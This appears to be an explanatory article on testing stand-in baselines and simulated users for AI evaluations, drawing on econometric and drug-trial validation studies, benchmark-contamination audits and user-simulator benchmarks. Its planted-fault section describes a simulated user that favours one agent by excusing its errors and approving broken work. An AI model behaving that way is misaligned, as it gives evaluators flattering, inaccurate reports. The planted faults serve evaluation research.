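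If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier rate, just short of doubling. But developers already used AI during the baseline period, so its total contribution is probably larger. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

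## How can a stand-in baseline be tested before it is trusted?

The most direct way to test a stand-in baseline is to use it in a study that already has a real one. The evaluator keeps the results of the group that had AI, replaces the control group with the stand-in and calculates the effect again. Economists call this a within-study comparison. Suppose 30% of people succeed with AI and 20% of the control group succeed. If the stand-in predicts 26%, the measured effect falls from 10 points to 4. Both calculations use the same AI group, so apart from chance, the 6-point gap is the stand-in's error.

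Testing a stand-in requires a real baseline to compare it with, but evaluators want stand-ins for cases that have no real baseline. A good test result therefore supports using the stand-in in a new case only if that case resembles the ones already tested.

### Survey samples instead of a control group

The best-known within-study comparison is a 1986 paper by the economist Robert LaLonde. It used data from National Supported Work, a US programme that gave people with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training. The programme had a randomised control group, which showed that training raised men's earnings in 1978 by about $886 and women's by about $851.

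LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys. As Imbens and Xu recount in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024), the men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while those in the surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000. LaLonde adjusted for these differences with the standard methods of the time, and also tried smaller survey samples, such as ones that left out men with jobs. Many of the estimates were still large and negative, as if training had reduced earnings. They also varied widely, and how well a model fitted the data was little help in finding the right one.

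In 1999 two other economists, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba, seemed to show that the method could work after all. They limited their analysis to the men whose 1974 earnings were on record and used propensity scores to discard survey men who were unlike the trainees. Their estimates came close to the experimental result for these men, which was $1,794.

Imbens and Xu tried ten methods, most of them modern, on the same data and found that the success was fragile. With one survey, after they limited the comparison to similar men, the estimates centred on the experimental result of $1,911. With the other survey, the same procedure gave only negative estimates, although the experimental result was $306. That gap could be due to chance. But the modern methods also failed on LaLonde's original, larger sample of men, where most of them gave fairly similar but wrong estimates.

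An average can also be right when the estimates that make it up are wrong. In the successful case, before Imbens and Xu removed the dissimilar men, one method's average was close to the experimental result. But its estimates for men with different characteristics ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, while those from the experiment ranged from −$236 to $3,817. A safety evaluator who cares about one vulnerable group would have to test the baseline separately for that group.

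### Insurance records instead of drug trials

In medicine, one such exercise is RCT-DUPLICATE, in which researchers tried to reproduce 32 randomised drug trials using US insurance records (Wang and Schneeweiss, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, 2023). They compared patients who had started one drug with patients who had started another, matched on more than 100 characteristics. Both groups came from the records, so this tested the whole comparison and not only the baseline.

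| | All 32 trials | 16 copied closely | Other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trial and database effects | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion about statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |

The researchers had picked trials they could plausibly reproduce with insurance records, and they defined "copied closely" only after running into difficulties. The overall correlation also depended on a few trials, since removing one or two possible outliers gave values between 0.44 and 0.86.

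Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, later collected 106 such pairs, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 in the 62 pairs where the emulation closely copied the trial. These lower figures are probably a better guide to what to expect from an ordinary study.

The worst mismatch shows why copying the trial's conditions matters. In IMPACT, a trial of treatments for chronic lung disease, the main outcome was 15% less frequent with the new treatment. In the insurance records it was 13% more frequent, and both results were statistically significant. Patients in the trial had to stop their existing maintenance medicines at the start, which few patients do in ordinary care, so the two studies tested different questions. According to Wang and colleagues, a follow-up analysis traced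 much of the disagreement in RCT-DUPLICATE to three features that records capture badly: stopping existing treatment, starting the new one in hospital, and effects that take a long time to appear.

### Forecasts made before the results

A researcher who already knows the right answer can adjust the stand-in until it agrees. RCT-DUPLICATE guarded against this by registering each protocol before comparing outcomes. In two cases it also finished its forecast before the trial's results were public, and both forecasts agreed with the trial on every measure. However, one of the two, the prostate cancer trial PRONOUNCE, was an easy test. Its confidence interval ran from a 41% lower risk to a 179% higher one, so almost any forecast would have agreed.

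Language models make this precaution more important. Researchers often have a model reproduce published experiments and, if it does well, use it to simulate new ones. Hullman and colleagues call this "validate-then-simulate". But the published results may have been in the model's training data. Forecasts made before an experiment is finished, like those OpenAI registered for GPT-5.4, avoid this problem.

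### How close is close enough?

Evaluators should decide in advance how large an error they can accept. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) proposes an equivalence margin, which is the largest gap between the simulated and real effects that still counts as a match. The margin has to be small compared with the effect. If a safeguard reduces harmful answers by 2 points and the margin is 3 points, a simulation that always predicts no change will pass.

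The human study also has to be precise enough to test the simulation. In one of the paper's examples, the estimated effect on people was 2.9 facts, but the estimate was so uncertain that even a perfect simulation couldn't be shown to match the real effect more closely than about 1.3 facts. A small human study can therefore only rule out very inaccurate simulators.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, recommends comparing any score with two reference points. The lower one is a simple statistical prediction made without a language model, because even the top-ranked language model can do worse than this. The upper one is how well one group of real people predicts another, since no simulator can be expected to do much better.

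### Comparisons with a known answer

Some tests need no real baseline because the evaluator already knows what the result should be. The simplest is to compare a system with itself, which technology companies call an A/A test. If all users have the same model and the evaluator randomly splits them in half, any difference between the halves is a false alarm.

*Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) applied this test to the logs of an AI agent. A method that treated every message as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. Messages from the same user tend to have similar outcomes, so a few heavy users could shift the result. Suppose each user sends 50 messages, and the outcomes of any two messages from the same user have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average outcome is then 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as large as the method assumes, and a single measure gives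 a false alarm about 41% of the time instead of 5%. When the researchers analysed the data by user and recalibrated their thresholds, at least one of the seven measures gave a false alarm in 4.5% of the splits.

A simulated baseline can be tested by comparing the old model's simulated rate with its real one, as OpenAI did. Running the same model in both simulated arms is a weaker test because the errors in the two arms are then equal by design.

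Negative controls are outcomes that the intervention can't affect. LaLonde's data contain a good one, because training that began after 1975 can't have changed what people earned in 1975. When Imbens and Xu treated 1975 earnings as the outcome, the randomised control group correctly gave an effect close to zero. The survey samples gave large negative effects with every method, including those that had come close to the right answer for 1978. This would have been a useful warning to someone without the experiment's results. It doesn't prove that the main estimates were biased, because those also adjusted for 1975 earnings, which the negative control had to leave out.

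Lin and colleagues used the same idea to check whether an assistant's instructions had changed the simulated user's race. In a misuse study with a borrowed control group, the evaluator could compare scores on a test that everyone took before anyone had access to AI. If the borrowed group scored lower on that test, that difference can't be uplift.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. RCT-DUPLICATE checked 35 outcomes for which the researchers knew roughly what to expect, and 83% came out as expected. Pneumonia in the IMPACT comparison was one of those that did, even though the comparison's main result pointed in the wrong direction. Conversely, in five of the six comparisons where a checked outcome did not come out as expected, the main result agreed well with the trial. A negative control detects only errors that affect both it and the main outcome.

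### Planting a fault

A check that finds no faults may be unable to detect them. One way to test this is to introduce a fault deliberately. *CleanScore* (2026) did this for an audit of benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. It trained small models, some of them on the test questions, and ran the audit on them. The audit detected the leak in one of two model families. In the other, the estimated effect was larger, but scores varied about four times as much between training runs, so the interval around the estimate included zero.

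In the same experiment, the contaminated models' scores on the unused questions turned out to be a bad baseline. These models scored only 0.018 higher on the questions used in training than on the unused ones in one family, and 0.005 lower in the other. Training on some of the questions had apparently helped with the rest, so the scores on the unused questions could not be used to estimate how an uncontaminated model would have done.

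*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether three existing suites of measures for judging simulated users could detect ten planted faults, such as pursuing a different goal, forgetting requirements, stopping too early or approving broken work. The simulated users replayed real sessions in which people had worked with an AI agent on things like web apps and games. For each session, the researchers ran a normal version of the simulated user and a faulty one. A suite caught a fault if at least one of its measures reliably gave the faulty version a lower score.

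SimulatorArena, the suite by Dou and colleagues, caught six of the ten faults, as did SWE-Together, and VISTA caught five. All three missed a simulated user that favoured one agent by excusing its errors and praising its work. That fault matters most for a comparison of two systems, because it adds an error to only one system's results.

The researchers then built a suite that caught all ten. One of its measures compares simulated users' ranking of agents with a ranking based on real users' reactions. With the favouritism in place, agreement between the rankings fell by 0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. SimulatorArena's closest equivalent fell by 0.03, and its interval only just reached zero, so by this criterion SimulatorArena narrowly missed the favouritism.

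A second test showed a larger difference between the suites. When every replay with the favoured agents was faulty, the new measure scored a normal set of replays above a faulty set 99% of the time, compared with 64% for the best older measure. When only a tenth of those replays were faulty, the new measure's rate was 55%, little better than guessing. The designers also knew which ten faults they wanted to catch, so the perfect score doesn't show that the suite would catch other faults.

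### Obeying instructions is not the same as being realistic

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, September 2026) tests whether a simulated user follows its instructions. It uses 375 customer-service tasks from the tau-bench family, with GPT-5.5 always as the agent and one of seven models as the simulated user. A conversation passes only if the simulated user follows every applicable rule, such as waiting to be asked before giving information and not inventing facts.

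When only the simulated customer changed, the agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. In 24.4% of the agent's successful conversations, the customer had broken a rule. The most common fault was giving information too early, as when a customer opened with his name and phone number. This made the task easier, since the agent made about one fewer tool call on average in successful conversations, but it barely changed how often the agent succeeded.

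Jain and Sandhu state that they measure obedience, not resemblance to people. A real customer may well give a phone number before anyone asks for it, so a perfectly obedient simulated customer could be less realistic than a careless one. Their score can show that a test ran as designed, but not that real customers would have given the same result. The grader, a language model, also missed some faults. In 54 of 658 phone-support conversations, the simulated customer failed to carry out a required action, and the grader passed 23 of those 54 on every rule.

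### Why looking real is not enough

As with OpenAI's simulated tools, a simulator can fool a judge who has to tell real conversations from simulated ones and still give the wrong result. Suppose 90% of real users accept a refusal, while 10% keep pressing. The old assistant gives a harmful answer to 2% of the first group and 40% of the second. A new safeguard reduces the 40% to 10% and changes nothing else. Now compare two simulators, one that writes exactly like the 90% but never presses, and one with stilted wording that presses as often as people do:

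| Users | Judge's best possible accuracy | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | – | 5.8% | 2.8% | 3 points |
| Natural wording, never presses | 55% | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Stilted wording, presses as often as people | Near 100% | 5.8% | 2.8% | 3 points |

A judge who sees one real and one simulated conversation can identify the first simulator only when the real user presses, which happens one time in ten. Otherwise the judge has to guess, so the expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the result would look like guessing. Yet this simulator misses the safeguard's entire benefit. Judges can always identify the second simulator, but it gives the correct effect as long as the wording doesn't influence the assistant.

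Faults planted in the simulated users produced similar results. SimulatorArena includes a judge of this kind, and in nearly every sample it rated the simulated users that approved broken work as more human than the normal ones. Stopping conversations too early also raised some of the new suite's realism scores, because the normal simulated users talked for longer than real people and cutting them off brought the average length closer to the real one.

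*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* tested whether LLMs that give more realistic answers also estimate effects more accurately, using data from 59,508 people in 62 countries. The two were only weakly correlated, and choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers sometimes made the estimated effect less accurate.

The most realistic simulator isn't necessarily the best at ranking AI systems either. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator with the most human-like behaviour overall scored 87 out of 100 for behaviour, but its ranking of nine agents had only 0.44 agreement with real users' ranking. SimulatorArena's simulator scored 79 for behaviour and had 0.67 agreement. With only nine agents, the difference between 0.44 and 0.67 could easily be due to chance.

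### How long does a validation last?

A validation applies to the model, users and tools that the evaluator tested, and a change to any of them can invalidate it immediately.

The easiest change to overlook is a change in the model that plays the user. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ran the same simulator design with three different underlying models. It scored 87 for realistic behaviour with one model, and 73 and 72 with the others. An evaluator who upgrades the model behind a simulated user should therefore treat the result as a new simulator.

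A stand-in baseline can also fail when the system under test is new. König and colleagues give examples from AI research in which substitutes for full experiments worked well until conditions changed. Some rules for predicting a large model's performance from small ones hold only while the mix of training data stays the same. Methods that estimate a benchmark score from a few of its questions fail for the strongest models, which are the ones safety evaluators most need to assess.

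Users also adapt. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) analyses this mathematically, treating the prompts a model receives as partly a result of its earlier answers. A fixed set of old prompts leaves out this reaction, and a simulated user may not react as people would. If a new model is much better at medical questions, for example, people may start bringing it more serious ones, and a simulator tested on last year's conversations wouldn't reflect that change.

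Evaluators can check whether a simulator still matches reality by regularly collecting a random sample of real cases and comparing them with their simulated versions. If the real and simulated outcomes differ in 15% of cases, 200 pairs measure the simulator's average error to within about 5 percentage points, and a margin of 2 points takes about 1,400 pairs. Keeping the original test cases helps evaluators find the cause of a mismatch. If an updated simulator no longer reproduces the old results, the update is probably the cause. If it still reproduces them but disagrees with the new sample, the users, the tools or the system under test have probably changed.
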